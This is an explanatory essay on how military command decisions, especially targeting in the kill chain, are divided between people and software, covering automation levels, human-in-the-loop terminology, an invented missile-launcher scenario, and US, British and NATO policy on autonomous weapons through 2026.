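# Dividing Roles Between Humans and Machines in Military Command

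## How a military decision is made and where machines enter it

Military command and control is the work of deciding what an armed force should achieve and directing people, weapons and supplies to achieve it. Commanders have always shared this work with scouts who report, staff officers who plan, and subordinates who carry out orders and decide what the orders leave open. Over roughly the past decade, they have begun to share it with software. Programs now identify vehicles in drone video, draft plans for headquarters and, in some weapons, trigger the shot. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, cites reports of such software being used in Israel's campaign in Gaza and in the war between Russia and Ukraine.

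Most of the argument over this change is about which parts of a decision can be given to a machine, which must stay with a person, and whether a state gains or loses by being strict about what stays with a person. To follow it, readers need a rough picture of how officers reach a decision without machines.

### Command and control

In the phrase "command and control", command means setting the purpose, priorities and limits of an operation, and control means directing forces to carry it out. In the Australian Defence Force's *Command* (2024), a doctrine manual for officers, command belongs to one named person, never to a headquarters or a committee. That person can delegate tasks and authority but stays answerable for the result. This can include criminal responsibility under Australian law for war crimes by subordinates, if the commander knew of them or recklessly ignored the signs, and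 failed to act.

The four parts of control are direction, feedback, information and communication. The U.S. Army's *Mission Command* (2019) describes command as more of an art and control as more of a science, because control deals largely with things a staff can measure, such as how fast a column moves, how much it consumes and what effect a given weapon has.

Machines therefore enter mainly through control, where the measuring is done, but the division is not exact. The Australian manual describes a sequence from sensor to decision in which processing turns data into information, analysis turns information into knowledge, and judgement turns knowledge into understanding. It places knowledge in people's minds and holds that technology can help there without replacing them. The manual states this as doctrine and offers no test of it. Software that ranks targets or compares plans already does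 some of the analysis that the manual assigns to people.

Commanders also decide how tightly to control their subordinates. In prescriptive command, subordinates send information up, receive detailed orders, and have little room to depart from the plan. In mission command, the commander states the intent and the limits and leaves the method to subordinates. Prussian officers developed mission command during the nineteenth century, after Napoleon beat their army at Jena in 1806. They reasoned that an officer in the field often knew more about the battle than the general staff did. The German army wrote the practice, *Auftragstaktik*, into its drill regulations in 1888.

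Most Western forces now profess mission command, though they don't all mean the same thing by it. NATO describes it as clear central intent with decentralised execution. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* argues that decisions must be decentralised too, since soldiers at the bottom carry out the plan even in the Russian army.

In practice commanders mix the two styles. Before the attack on the French village of Hamel in 1918, the Australian general John Monash wanted tanks to lead, but his subordinates preferred infantry behind a rolling barrage, and he agreed. Once the fighting began, he allowed no departures from the plan. His corps took its objectives in 93 minutes. The Australian Defence Force generally prefers mission command but uses prescriptive command when a miscalculation could be calamitous, and usually for offensive cyber operations.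 Mission command depends on a subordinate who understands the purpose of an order and notices when the order no longer suits the situation, which is probably why it comes up so often in arguments about machines.

### The decision cycle

John Boyd, a US Air Force pilot turned strategist, described German mission command as a contract in which the subordinate agrees to serve the superior's intent and the superior agrees to give the subordinate wide freedom in how to do so. He is better known for the repeating decision cycle called the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act). He devised it to explain air combat, in which a pilot spots another aircraft, works out what it is doing, picks a manoeuvre, flies it and looks again. The popular lesson is to complete the loop faster than the opponent, who then keeps responding to a situation that has already passed.

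Johnson (2022), in *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines*, argues that the popular version of the loop leaves out what Boyd cared about most, which is orientation. In this step, a person forms a view of what is going on from what they have observed. Boyd's list of influences on that view includes genetic heritage, culture, earlier experience and unfolding circumstances. In his fuller 1995 diagram, orientation affects every other step by shaping what commanders look for, which options they think of and how they act, and the results then reshape their orientation. Two officers can therefore look at the same photograph of a parked lorry and go on to seek different information and consider different options. If one of them has misread the situation, going through the loop faster only leads that officer to take the wrong action sooner.

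Critics cited by Johnson say the loop is simplistic, too focused on speed, impossible to test and of little use above the level of a dogfight. Its defenders answer that Boyd meant it as an analogy for how commanders and organisations think. I think that defence is fair, but it concedes that the loop doesn't literally describe how decisions are made.

 An analogy cannot show that the faster side wins, or that speeding up one step improves the whole.

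The loop still helps identify which step of a decision a question concerns. Software plainly speeds up observation, because it filters more sensor data than any team of analysts could look at, but its effect on orientation is less clear. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* warns that programs that suggest what will probably happen next rely on historical data, and so may narrow the range of interpretations a commander considers. Johnson goes further and doubts that machines can reliably take part in orientation. He wrote in mid-2022, before language models reached military planning tools, so that part of his argument needs newer evidence, though his reading of Boyd does not depend on it.

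### The kill chain and the machines in it

Boyd's loop fits almost any contested decision. The kill chain is narrower and covers the steps from finding a target to striking it and assessing the result. American officers usually count six:

- find: notice something that may be a target
- fix: establish what it is and exactly where
- track: keep hold of it as it moves
- target: choose a weapon and obtain authority to use it
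- engage: strike
- assess: check what the strike did

The chain is part of a longer targeting cycle, which Blanchard and Bruun condense from several countries' doctrines into four phases: setting goals, developing lists of targets, carrying out the mission and assessing the effect. The military uses force in the third phase, but the decision to use it may have begun in the first.

A decision-support system is software that informs or recommends while a person formally decides. It may describe (flag a vehicle in a video), predict (forecast where a column is heading) or recommend (nominate a target, propose a plan). Such systems can serve in any phase of the cycle, although Blanchard and Bruun consider their use in setting overall goals more an aspiration than a reality. *AI for Military Decision-Making* (2025), from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says commanders are especially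 interested in these systems at the operational level, between the single battle and national strategy, where they must combine a great deal of information quickly.

*Designing Lawful Military AI* (Assaad and Dorsey, 2025) recounts that Project Maven, a Pentagon programme, began as a tool for analysing video, and that operators experimented with it and started using it for targeting. A legal review of the video tool would not have covered its use in targeting.

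Planning is the other point at which machines enter the decision. The US Army's full planning process has seven steps, from receiving a mission to issuing orders. In *Re-Envisioning Command and Control*, McDowell, Novoseller and colleagues (2024) sketch software that would draft, analyse and compare plans simultaneously while officers correct it by speaking or drawing. The paper presents a vision from army researchers that has not been tested in a trial. They also see a danger in automating repetition and group discussion, which look wasteful but help a staff form a shared understanding of the plan.

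An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. It may or may not contain AI. The weapon compares sensor readings with a target profile that people set in advance. People therefore still decide which class of targets to attack, and the weapon applies that decision to a particular object.

Three loop terms describe where the person stands:

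- In the loop, a person must approve each action. The crew of a Patriot, an American air-defence missile system, is in the loop in manual mode, because an operator has to order each engagement.
- On the loop, a person can intervene. In the Patriot's auto-fire mode the system engages without waiting for the operator, and a crew that watches and can stop it is on the loop.
- Out of the loop, no person takes part after activation. The landmine, which some analysts class as an autonomous weapon, is the oldest familiar case.

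The Patriot changes category when its mode changes, which is a good reason to distrust any list that assigns each system to a single category. Engineers classify systems on finer scales of automation. The boundary still matters for policy because the Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons does not cover decision-support systems, as Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems*.

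### Three duties in attack

The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, places three duties on anyone who plans or orders an attack. Distinction means directing attacks only at military targets, never at civilian property or civilians taking no part in the fighting. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete military advantage. Precautions mean taking constant care, including verifying the target, choosing weapons and timing that spare civilians as far as feasible, and calling off the attack if the facts change. Assaad and Dorsey stress that commanders keep these duties whatever technology they use.

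Each duty requires both measurement and judgement, and distinction involves the most measurement. A vehicle's length, heat and movements are evidence of what it is, but someone has to judge whether that evidence is good enough to act on. What a building is currently used for is often a matter of judgement too. For precautions, staff can calculate flight times and blast radii, but someone has to judge which further checks are feasible while a threat is live.

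Proportionality is especially hard to judge because deaths and military advantage share no unit. A staff can estimate how many people a blast would probably kill, but no instrument measures whether that number is excessive for the sake of destroying one launcher. Assaad and Dorsey note that developers rarely build safeguards for proportionality or for estimating collateral damage into their systems, and they suspect that doing so is technically impossible. That seems right for judging whether the deaths are excessive, but too strong for estimating them. Blanchard and Bruun mention commentators who think software could improve such estimates, for instance by mapping critical infrastructure.

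### The launcher case

The following case and its numbers are invented. A headquarters receives a drone image of a possible missile launcher parked beside a civilian depot. The intelligence staff expect the launcher to move in twelve minutes, based on the habits of enemy crews. A guided rocket needs two minutes to arrive, so people have ten minutes to decide.

In the first version of this example, no software is involved. An image analyst sees a long vehicle with a tubular object under netting. It could be a launcher, or a crane lorry that belongs to the depot. She asks the drone crew for another angle, compares reference photographs and after four minutes reports "probably a launcher". Meanwhile, the crew fixes the vehicle's position and keeps it in view. A targeting officer spends the next three minutes working out which weapons are in range, what each would do to the depot and who is likely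 to be inside. The estimate of who is inside is partly guesswork, because nobody in the room knows when the shift changes.

The colonel in command has three minutes left. A legal adviser tells him whether the facts as reported would permit a strike and which fact the answer depends on, but she does not decide. He has to judge whether "probably" is good enough and weigh the threat from the launcher, which may be about to fire on a town or may be empty, against the danger to the people in the depot. He also has to consider whether a smaller warhead would be enough, or whether to wait until the vehicle reaches open road and risk losing it. The decision may not be his, because rules of engagement often reserve strikes with high expected civilian harm for a more senior officer, and contacting that officer takes up part of the same ten minutes.

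Now give the headquarters software that detects, ranks and recommends.

| Step | With no software | With software |
|---|---|---|
| Find | Analyst spots the shape | Program flags it in seconds, with a confidence score of 0.87 |
| Fix and track | Drone crew holds the vehicle in view | Program follows it and alerts the crew if it moves |
| Target: prepare | Officer compares weapons and estimates harm | Program ranks it first of forty contacts, proposes a rocket and estimates casualties |
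| Target: authorise | Colonel, with legal advice | Colonel, with legal advice |
| Engage | Rocket crew fires on his order | Rocket crew fires on his order |
| Assess | Analyst studies new images | Program compares images and the analyst checks |

Preparation now takes one minute instead of seven, so the colonel has nine minutes to decide. His authority has not changed, but the information he receives has. The score of 0.87 reflects how closely the image resembles the launchers in the developers' training data. It is not the probability that this is a lawful target, and a good decoy might score just as high. The casualty estimate can be no more accurate than the information someone once entered about the depot. The ranking also affects where he looks, and he will probably never examine the contacts near the bottom of the list.

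The colonel could use the extra six minutes to order a second drone pass, ring someone who knows the depot, or strike early, before a missile leaves the launcher. He could also approve this target and go on to the next contact, which worries critics most. Assaad and Dorsey cite reporting from Gaza that systems built to generate targets in large numbers contributed to strikes that increased civilian harm, partly because the systems had limited accuracy. They rely on reporting, and the effects of the pace that commanders demanded are hard to separate from those of the software's errors. Pace is also a command decision, and someone may have made it months earlier by setting how many targets a day the headquarters should process. If the colonel is tired and the program has been right all week, automation bias (the tendency to follow a machine's output without enough checking) may also reduce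 his approval to a formality.

If engineers connected the same detector to the rocket launcher and set it to fire at anything that scored above 0.85, the headquarters would have an autonomous weapon instead of a decision support tool, even though the detector's code was unchanged. A false identification, which previously did harm only if a person believed it and acted on it, would now lead to a strike unless somebody intervened. The colonel would still make a judgement about civilians, but he would make it when he accepted the threshold and the area of operation, before anyone had seen the depot.

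## Splitting a decision into tasks for people and machines

Function allocation means deciding task by task whether a human, a machine or both should do the work. The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES) describes the usual procedure. Psychologists start with what the system has to achieve and work backwards to the conditions that must hold along the way. They then use established theory or simulator trials to predict whether a person or a machine would do each resulting task more reliably and cheaply. Most tasks assigned to people go better with some help from a machine, so the work is often allocated to both.

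In the launcher case, the headquarters wants to stop the launcher from firing without unlawfully harming the people in the depot. Working backwards from that goal, it needs someone to authorise the strike, choose a weapon, estimate who is in the depot, identify the vehicle and find it. It then needs a way to predict whether a person or a machine would do each task better.

### Fitts's list

Fitts, Henneman and colleagues (1951), in *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System*, offered the first general answer. They were ten American psychologists advising on which jobs in future air traffic control should go to people. Their list has eleven entries, which de Winter and Dodou (2011), in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, reprint. In slightly shortened form, they are:

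| People did better at | Machines did better at |
|---|---|
| Detecting very faint light or sound | Responding fast to signals and applying great force smoothly and precisely |
| Perceiving patterns in light or sound | Repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Holding information briefly, then erasing all of it |
| Storing a great deal for a long time and recalling what is relevant | Deductive reasoning, including computation |
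| Inductive reasoning | Doing many different things at once |
| Judgement | |

Some entries rested on measurements. In one experiment, researchers blindfolded and disoriented pilots in flight, then showed them their instruments. The pilots took 1.55 seconds on average to start levelling the aircraft, and an automatic pilot would have reacted much faster. The psychologists admitted that other entries were little better than informed opinion.

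Taken literally, Fitts's list has the machine calculate flight times and blast radii, while people identify the shape under the netting and make the judgement about civilians. Giving people the task of identifying the shape now looks outdated. A modern detector perceives patterns, and it learned to do so by generalising from labelled examples, which is a form of inductive reasoning. De Winter and Dodou had conceded by 2011 that some of the list's eleven statements no longer held. Fitts wrote in 1962 that the attempt to make a list had been "trivial and somewhat misleading".

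In its defence, the 1951 list compared people only with "present-day machines", and it came with a warning that nobody could foresee what engineers would build later. De Winter and Dodou also argue that critics misread the list's purpose. On their reading, it is a theory of which tasks engineers hand over to machines, and its main claim that engineers automate a task when a machine does it better is still correct. An armed force can still compare people with machines without relying on the 1951 answers, but it has to repeat the comparison whenever the machine or the enemy changes. For example, a detector that outperforms analysts on clear photographs may do worse than they do once the enemy starts using decoys.

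### Ten levels of automation

Fitts's list puts each task in one of two columns, although a person and a machine can share a task in many ways. In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, who were studying remotely operated undersea vehicles at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, set out a scale of ten levels. In the version most used since 2000, the levels are:

1. The computer offers no help, and the person makes every decision and takes every action.
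2. The computer offers a complete set of options.
3. The computer narrows the options to a few.
4. The computer suggests one option.
5. The computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. The computer allows the person a limited time to veto the action before carrying it out automatically.
7. The computer acts automatically and then always informs the person.
8. The computer acts automatically and informs the person only if asked.
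9. The computer acts automatically and informs the person only if it decides to.
10. The computer decides everything and acts on its own, ignoring the person.

The colonel's work changes a good deal even between the lower levels. At level 2 he sees every weapon in range and the option to wait, while at level 4 he sees one rocket and has to think of the alternatives himself under time pressure.

Levels 1 to 5 count as "in the loop", because nothing happens until a person approves it. Level 6 corresponds to "on the loop" and level 10 to "out of the loop". A Patriot crew works at about level 5 in manual mode and about level 6 in auto-fire mode. Levels 7 to 9 don't fit any of these terms well, because a person who learns of a strike afterwards can't stop it but may be able to prevent the next one.

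The scale mostly concerns who chooses and who acts. It leaves open who gathered the evidence behind the choice and who interpreted it.

### Four stages, each with its own level

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each stage has its own level of automation, from fully manual to fully automatic, so a designer makes a separate decision for each. The designer predicts how that decision will affect people's workload, their grasp of the situation, their readiness to check the machine and their skills, then considers how reliable the machine is and how serious the consequences of a wrong action would be.

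Suppose two headquarters face the launcher. One has bought software that only finds and follows vehicles. The other has bought software that also identifies and ranks them, makes recommendations, and sends the firing command once the colonel approves. Both headquarters have a human in the loop, since neither can fire without the colonel.

| Stage | Finding software only | Full package |
|---|---|---|
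| Gathering | Mostly automatic: the program flags vehicles and follows them, and the analyst directs the drone | Fully automatic: the program also directs the drone |
| Analysing | Manual: the analyst identifies the vehicle and an officer estimates who is in the depot | Fully automatic: the program scores and ranks the vehicle and estimates casualties |
| Choosing | Level 1: the staff set out three options and the colonel picks one | Level 5: the program proposes one rocket and the colonel approves or refuses |
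| Acting | Manual: the rocket crew fires on the colonel's order | Automatic: the colonel's approval launches the rocket |

With the finding software, the colonel still has only three or four minutes, and he spends them questioning people who have looked at the evidence. He can ask the analyst why she said "probably", and she can tell him that the tube looks right but the wheels don't. With the full package he has about nine minutes, but nobody in the room has formed an independent view of the vehicle, so he has no one to question about it. He can look at the image himself, though he is less practised at this than the analyst, or accept the score.

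The full package might still be the better purchase. If its identifications are more accurate than the analyst's, and the launcher would otherwise fire on a town, the extra minutes could save lives. A buyer can tell from the four settings what work the colonel will have left, but needs a trial to find out how well he will do it.

### What changes for the people left with the rest

Function allocation appears to assume that moving a task from a person to a machine changes neither that task nor the remaining ones. Sidney Dekker and David Woods, who study human error, reject this as the "substitution myth". They argue that a computer brought in to make up for a human weakness also gives people new strengths and weaknesses, often unexpected ones. In the launcher case, the analyst who used to identify vehicles now checks a program's identifications. She handles fewer raw images, so she gets less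 practice and may gradually lose the skill her checks depend on. In 1951, Fitts and colleagues similarly warned that a pilot who relied too much on the autopilot could lose skill in flying by hand.

Some evidence from office work supports this. William Barry and Aaron Wilcox of the US Army War College cite a Microsoft-funded survey of 319 "knowledge workers" in an article for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point. The survey found that people who used generative AI moved from gathering information to verifying it, and from solving problems to fitting the machine's answers into their work. Because it was a survey and covered neither soldiers nor decisions made under fire, it supports the general pattern more than any estimate of how large the shift would be in a headquarters.

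Dekker and Woods conclude that designers should stop asking who does what and ask how people and machines can coordinate. De Winter and Dodou reply that theories of cooperation, however useful, don't determine whether an engineer should automate a given function. They are right, because the engineer has to decide this to build the system, but they don't answer the point about side effects. Parasuraman and colleagues accept that automation changes human activity, and their method requires designers to predict how. In practice, that means allocating the tasks, working out what job each person now has, and changing the allocation if that job is one people do badly.

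Jamieson and Skraaning, who study how operators work with automation, think that models of levels and stages of automation may not describe how people behave in complex systems. They want researchers to study the problems that designers of real systems face instead of artificial tasks. If they are right, the table of settings for the two headquarters still accurately describes the equipment but poorly predicts what the colonel will do on a difficult night.

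### What the loop terms hide

*The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026), by a US Army lawyer, argues that the Pentagon should stop using the loop terms to judge AI, partly because whether a person is in or on the loop depends on where someone draws it. A driver using adaptive cruise control is in the loop if it includes steering and switching the system on, but only on the loop if it covers just speed and distance. The same dispute arises over the uncrewed aircraft that the US Air Force is developing to fly with its fighters. A pilot "calls plays" and the aircraft carry them out. Some people would put that pilot on the loop, while Anders Fogh Rasmussen, a former NATO secretary general, considers a human who gives only the initial order to be out of it.

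DiNapoli also objects that the terms set no minimum for what the person does. Someone who only presses a button whenever a light comes on is in the loop, just like someone who understands the evidence and can change the result. His military example is C-RAM, an American gun system that shoots down incoming rockets, artillery shells and mortar rounds. It detects and tracks them automatically, and an operator certifies the target, usually with very little time before the gun fires hundreds of rounds. A former operator said that even this limited role was nearing the limits of human reaction.

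A person "on the loop" is supposed to watch attentively and be ready to step in. Fitts and colleagues gave good reasons to doubt that people can do this for long. They cited evidence that people grow bored and inattentive during long periods with little to do, and sometimes fall asleep. They also pointed out that nobody can take over sensibly in an emergency unless they have already been following the situation. They proposed reversing the roles, so that people did the active work and machines monitored them for breaches of basic safety rules, such as assigning two aircraft to the same block of airspace. Applied to a headquarters, this would mean that an officer plans the strike and a program raises an alarm if the aim point is on a list of protected sites.

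The loop terms still work well for one narrow purpose, stating whether a person must approve a given action before it happens. DiNapoli grants that they may suit single, clearly defined decisions. Much of the confusion over boundaries disappears if the speaker names the action, for example "a person approves each rocket". The lack of a minimum standard for human involvement is harder to fix. DiNapoli would judge the whole system by meaningful human control, which requires that a person have enough information, time and authority for the decision to be theirs.

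### Choices that come before approval

Approval comes late in the kill chain, and earlier steps may already have limited what a person can decide. If one morning's drone video contains 2,000 vehicles and the program passes on only the forty with the highest scores, the colonel can refuse any of the forty, but nobody reviews the other 1,960, which might include a well-camouflaged launcher. Human approval can therefore catch a vehicle that the program wrongly included, but not one that it wrongly left out.

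People also make choices long before an operation starts, including how to design the equipment, and a review confined to the people in the loop would miss those choices. In 2017 the US destroyer *John S. McCain* turned into the path of an oil tanker near Singapore, and ten sailors died. DiNapoli recounts that the Navy first blamed the crew, but civilian investigators then found that the design of the ship's touch-screen steering system had made the crew's errors more likely.

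Reports from Gaza describe software that generates targets in large numbers, and Barry and Wilcox name one such system, Israel's Lavender. They write that people should have overseen Lavender but instead used it to offload the decision. They claim that this "arguably" led to more violence but give no figures.

The four-stage model handles early filtering better than the loop terms do, because a designer who uses it has to state how much of the analysis is automatic. That doesn't stop the filter from rejecting something important. An analyst can partly check for this by reviewing a random sample of what the program rejected, but a sample of fifty from the 1,960 has a less than 3 per cent chance of including the one hidden launcher. Sampling would expose a filter that fails often but would probably miss one that fails rarely, and even a rare failure could leave a missile free to fire.

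### Tactical, operational and strategic decisions

The right allocation also depends on the kind of decision. Officers distinguish tactical decisions (about a single fight), operational ones (about how battles and movements fit together in a campaign) and strategic ones (about what the war is for and how far to take it). The three kinds differ roughly as follows, though with plenty of exceptions.

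| | Tactical | Operational | Strategic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time available | Seconds to hours | Hours to weeks | Days to years, but minutes in a nuclear alert |
| Data | Many sensor readings and many similar past cases | Mixed reports, some of them old or false | Few comparable cases |
| Reversibility | None once a weapon hits | Fair until forces move, then poor | Poor, since the other side has already reacted |
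| Clarity of goal | Usually clear | Several goals compete | Leaders disagree or change their minds |
| Allocation | Machines gather and track, and may act within limits that people set beforehand | Machines calculate and compare, while people frame the problem and choose | Machines gather information and test assumptions, while people set goals and choose |

At the tactical level, the shortage of time is a reason to automate, and the permanence of the result is a reason not to. In *Autonomy and the Future Force*, Massie (2016), a Royal Air Force officer, proposes deciding between them by ranking tasks by how novel their setting is. In a repetitive setting, a commander can predict what the machine will do, so he can trust it and supervise it lightly. An enemy who reacts makes the setting novel, so the need for supervision usually rises as forces get closer to the enemy. A Patriot battery in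 a major war seems to be an exception, but in Massie's example its task is repetitive because it scans a free-fire area that people have already cleared. An infantry patrol in a town may have just as little time, but nobody has simplified its setting in this way.

The launcher case is tactical, but the depot complicates it. The machine is suited to detection and tracking, but not to firing at anything above a threshold unless someone can first keep civilians out of the area.

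In their 1951 report, Fitts and colleagues also held that people should make decisions close to where the information comes from. Pilots know their fuel and the ice on their wings, so they should make the decisions on the spot, while ground controllers see traffic over a wide area and should coordinate it. Mission command rests on much the same idea. Networks that send every drone image to headquarters weaken the case for local decisions, though a crew at the scene will still know things that cameras miss.

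Barry and Wilcox consider AI most dangerous at the operational level, particularly in division and corps headquarters, where a staff has to respond to the current fight while planning the next one. They would welcome software for calculations, such as how long an infantry brigade needs to get from an airport to its objective over difficult ground, and how much fuel and ammunition it will use. This takes a talented planner several hours, but Barry and Wilcox say suitable software could do it in seconds. They are much warier of programs that draft whole plans. An operations officer told them that under pressure it is often easier "to edit than create", and they fear that a staff that only edits will stop offering its commander anything new.

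Their claim that generative AI cannot cope with unforeseen circumstances is weak. It rests largely on Barry's own research, and claims about what machines can't do have often proved wrong, as Fitts's list shows. The worry about editing doesn't depend on that claim, because even a very good draft directs the staff's attention to one way of seeing the problem. Officers could sketch their own plan before they open the program's, then use the machine to check fuel, distances and timing in both.

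At the strategic level, the main difficulty is settling the goal. A program can compare ways of reaching an objective, but it has no settled objective to work from while a cabinet is still arguing about whether to hold a province or trade it for a ceasefire. Forecasts are also hard to check because there are few similar cases. A nuclear alert has strategic stakes but leaves as little time as a tactical decision. That time pressure does not justify handing the choice to a machine, because no later decision could undo a mistake.

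### Which roles researchers have tested

Researchers have tested some of these roles far more than others. Hughes and Habli (2026), in *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, reviewed 54 experiments from 53 papers that appeared before April 2025. They grouped the experiments by how the members depended on one another, whether their roles were interchangeable, who led and how they communicated. Five types of team came up at least three times:

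| Type | Experiments | Arrangement | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI assistant | 18 | An AI contributes first or advises, and one person is in charge | Sorting images of dog breeds and everyday objects |
| Ad hoc dependency | 11 | Three or more members with different roles share the lead | A pilot, a photographer and an AI navigator photograph targets |
| Ad hoc forced dependency | 6 | One person leads one AI, and they must interact repeatedly to finish | A person and an AI-controlled drone search for hostages |
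| Paired equanimity | 4 | One person and one AI do the same job | Scoring goals in a video game |
| Group equanimity | 3 | Three or more members do the same job | Answering quiz questions |

In most of the experiments, the AI advised and the person made the final decision. The AI had an advisory role in 32 experiments and managed others in only two, while people managed in 20 and advised in four. A common human role, found in 18 experiments, was to accept or reject a recommendation. The colonel's role with the full package is similar, but the participants were mostly sorting images or playing games, where mistakes did not cost lives.

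Only seven experiments dealt with aviation, the military or space, and those include a simulated moon landing and spacecraft maintenance. None had a headquarters staff work on a campaign plan. By Hughes and Habli's coding, no experiment with more than one human had a single designated leader, whereas every military headquarters has one. Their search covered only papers with the phrase "human-AI team" in the title or keywords, so it will have missed work under other names, such as "human-autonomy teaming". They warn that findings from one type of team are unlikely to carry over to a very different type. A good result from one person sorting pictures with an AI is therefore weak evidence about a team of a colonel, an analyst, a targeting officer and a legal adviser who all depend on the same program.

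## What the rules reserve for people

The law of armed conflict places its duties on the people who plan and order attacks, but no treaty sets out how much of the work they must do themselves. Governments and campaigners have tried to set a standard with short phrases. American policy uses the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", British policy uses "context-appropriate human involvement", and campaigners and many smaller states use "meaningful human control". The phrases differ in whether they govern a weapon's design or its use, and in the minimum a person must do to comply.

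### The American directive

Directive 3000.09 is the Pentagon's main policy on autonomy in weapons. Ashton Carter, then deputy defence secretary, issued it in 2012, and the Biden administration revised it in January 2023. The central requirement of both *DoDD 3000.09* (2012) and *DoDD 3000.09* (2023) is that engineers design autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that the people in charge can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" whenever they use force.

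A semi-autonomous weapon, such as a missile that steers itself to a ship the crew picked out, engages only targets that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon can also select targets itself. Under the directive, a weapon is still autonomous if an operator watches it and can override it, so a Patriot battery in auto-fire mode counts as autonomous.

Neither version defines "appropriate". Human Rights Watch's *Review 2023 US Policy Autonomy Weapons Systems* (2023) called the revision a missed opportunity to clarify the term, and the Arms Control Association, an American research and advocacy group, made the same complaint. American diplomats had explained the word in a 2018 paper for the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons. They wanted it to be flexible because the right amount of human judgement varies with the weapon, the setting and even the function within a weapon. They added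 that a person can exercise judgement over the use of force without manually controlling the weapon, by deciding how, when, where and why to use it.

The directive therefore has no general requirement for a human in the loop, although people often say it does. An officer who switches on an autonomous weapon in a chosen area for a chosen hour may meet the standard without seeing any of the targets.

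The directive has most of its practical effect through the procedures it requires. Developers must verify the hardware and software and test the weapon under realistic conditions, and the armed services must write training and tactics for it. The weapon must finish its engagements within the time and area the commander intended, or else stop and request human input. The Department of Defense's summary adds that anyone who authorises, directs or operates such a weapon must do so with appropriate care and in line with the law of war, treaties, safety rules and rules of engagement.

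Some autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before any unit receives them. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The head of research joins them for the review before development, and the head of acquisition for the review before fielding. Four groups of weapons are exempt:

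- semi-autonomous weapons
- supervised weapons that defend a crewed base, ship or vehicle from sudden attack by hitting equipment, such as incoming missiles
- supervised weapons that defend uncrewed craft in the same way
- weapons that use non-lethal, non-physical force against equipment, such as jammers

The deputy secretary can also waive the senior review when a military need is urgent, though not the separate legal review.

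The directive doesn't cover mines, unguided munitions or autonomous systems that aren't weapons, such as a stand-alone program that ranks targets on a headquarters screen.

The 2023 revision mostly clarified the existing rules. Breaking Defense reported that it grew from 15 pages to 24 and added a flowchart and a working group to guide officials, but imposed no major new limits on development. An official quoted by DoD ManTech, a Pentagon manufacturing programme, called it "a clarification, not a major change".

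### Meaningful human control and the allied versions

Article 36, a British campaign group, brought "meaningful human control" into the debate in 2013. The standard concerns the person at the moment of decision, so a designer can't satisfy it alone. For example, an officer with only four seconds to read a screen doesn't have enough time to use it, even if it is well designed.

No government body has settled on a definition of this phrase either. The International Committee of the Red Cross came closest to spelling out what it means in practice in 2021, when it asked states to ban autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can sufficiently predict and those designed to attack people. For other autonomous weapons, it proposed limits on the types of target, the length and area of operation, and the number of strikes, as well as supervision by someone able to intervene.

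American officials have resisted the word "control", with some reason. A soldier steering a wire-guided missile has complete control of it but may know nothing about who is in the target building. A crew may judge an attack on a warship very carefully, then lose control of its homing missile at launch. Supporters of the term answer that control doesn't have to last until impact, and that the crew had it because they knew what the missile would hit, where and roughly when. The two sides disagree less than their slogans suggest. Their disagreement matters most for weapons that search an area for hours, because the person who activates them doesn't know precisely what they will hit, where or when.

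The British Ministry of Defence's 2022 policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, requires context-appropriate human involvement in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. This can mean watching the weapon in real time or setting its limits beforehand. The ministry also said that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop them. It did not define "fully autonomous", and it rejected a House of Lords committee's 2023 recommendation to adopt a working definition of autonomous weapons.

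NATO's 2021 AI strategy applies to all military uses of AI, including planning and targeting software, which the American directive does not cover. It has six principles: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and the reduction of bias. The responsibility principle calls for "appropriate levels of judgment and care", which is close to the American wording. The governability principle requires that people can detect unintended behaviour and switch the system off. The principles are political commitments that no court enforces.

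### The American changes of 2026

In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new edition of its joint targeting doctrine, the official procedures American forces use to decide what to fire at. The doctrine is unclassified, but the Pentagon did not release it. The public knows its contents through Bloomberg News, whose reporters reviewed a copy. NDTV published their report as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*.

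According to a new chapter on the future of targeting, humans currently initiate actions. The chapter envisages a move to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and warns that the speed of war and rivals' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". This would move humans from "in the loop" to "on the loop", and possibly "out of the loop".

The same document warns against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight, holds commanders responsible for obeying the law of war, and includes new material on reducing civilian harm. It also calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" on decisions made with AI but doesn't supply any.

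In a statement to Bloomberg, the Pentagon promised that a person is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and said that its AI doesn't select or strike targets autonomously. This sounds very different from the chapter, but both can be true because the statement describes the present and the chapter describes a possible future. The statement doesn't define "critical", however, and it is consistent with a Patriot in auto-fire mode only if the Patriot doesn't count as AI. The Pentagon also promised more than Directive 3000.09 requires, and it can abandon a press statement without changing any rule.

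On 5 June President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which orders faster adoption of AI across the armed forces and intelligence agencies. It gives the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and requires it to review the directive every year. The new version must ensure that AI systems "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". The memorandum keeps commanders accountable and requires AI to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and its outcomes and take corrective action as needed. That definition works well for planning software, but no one can take corrective action on a rocket after it has landed.

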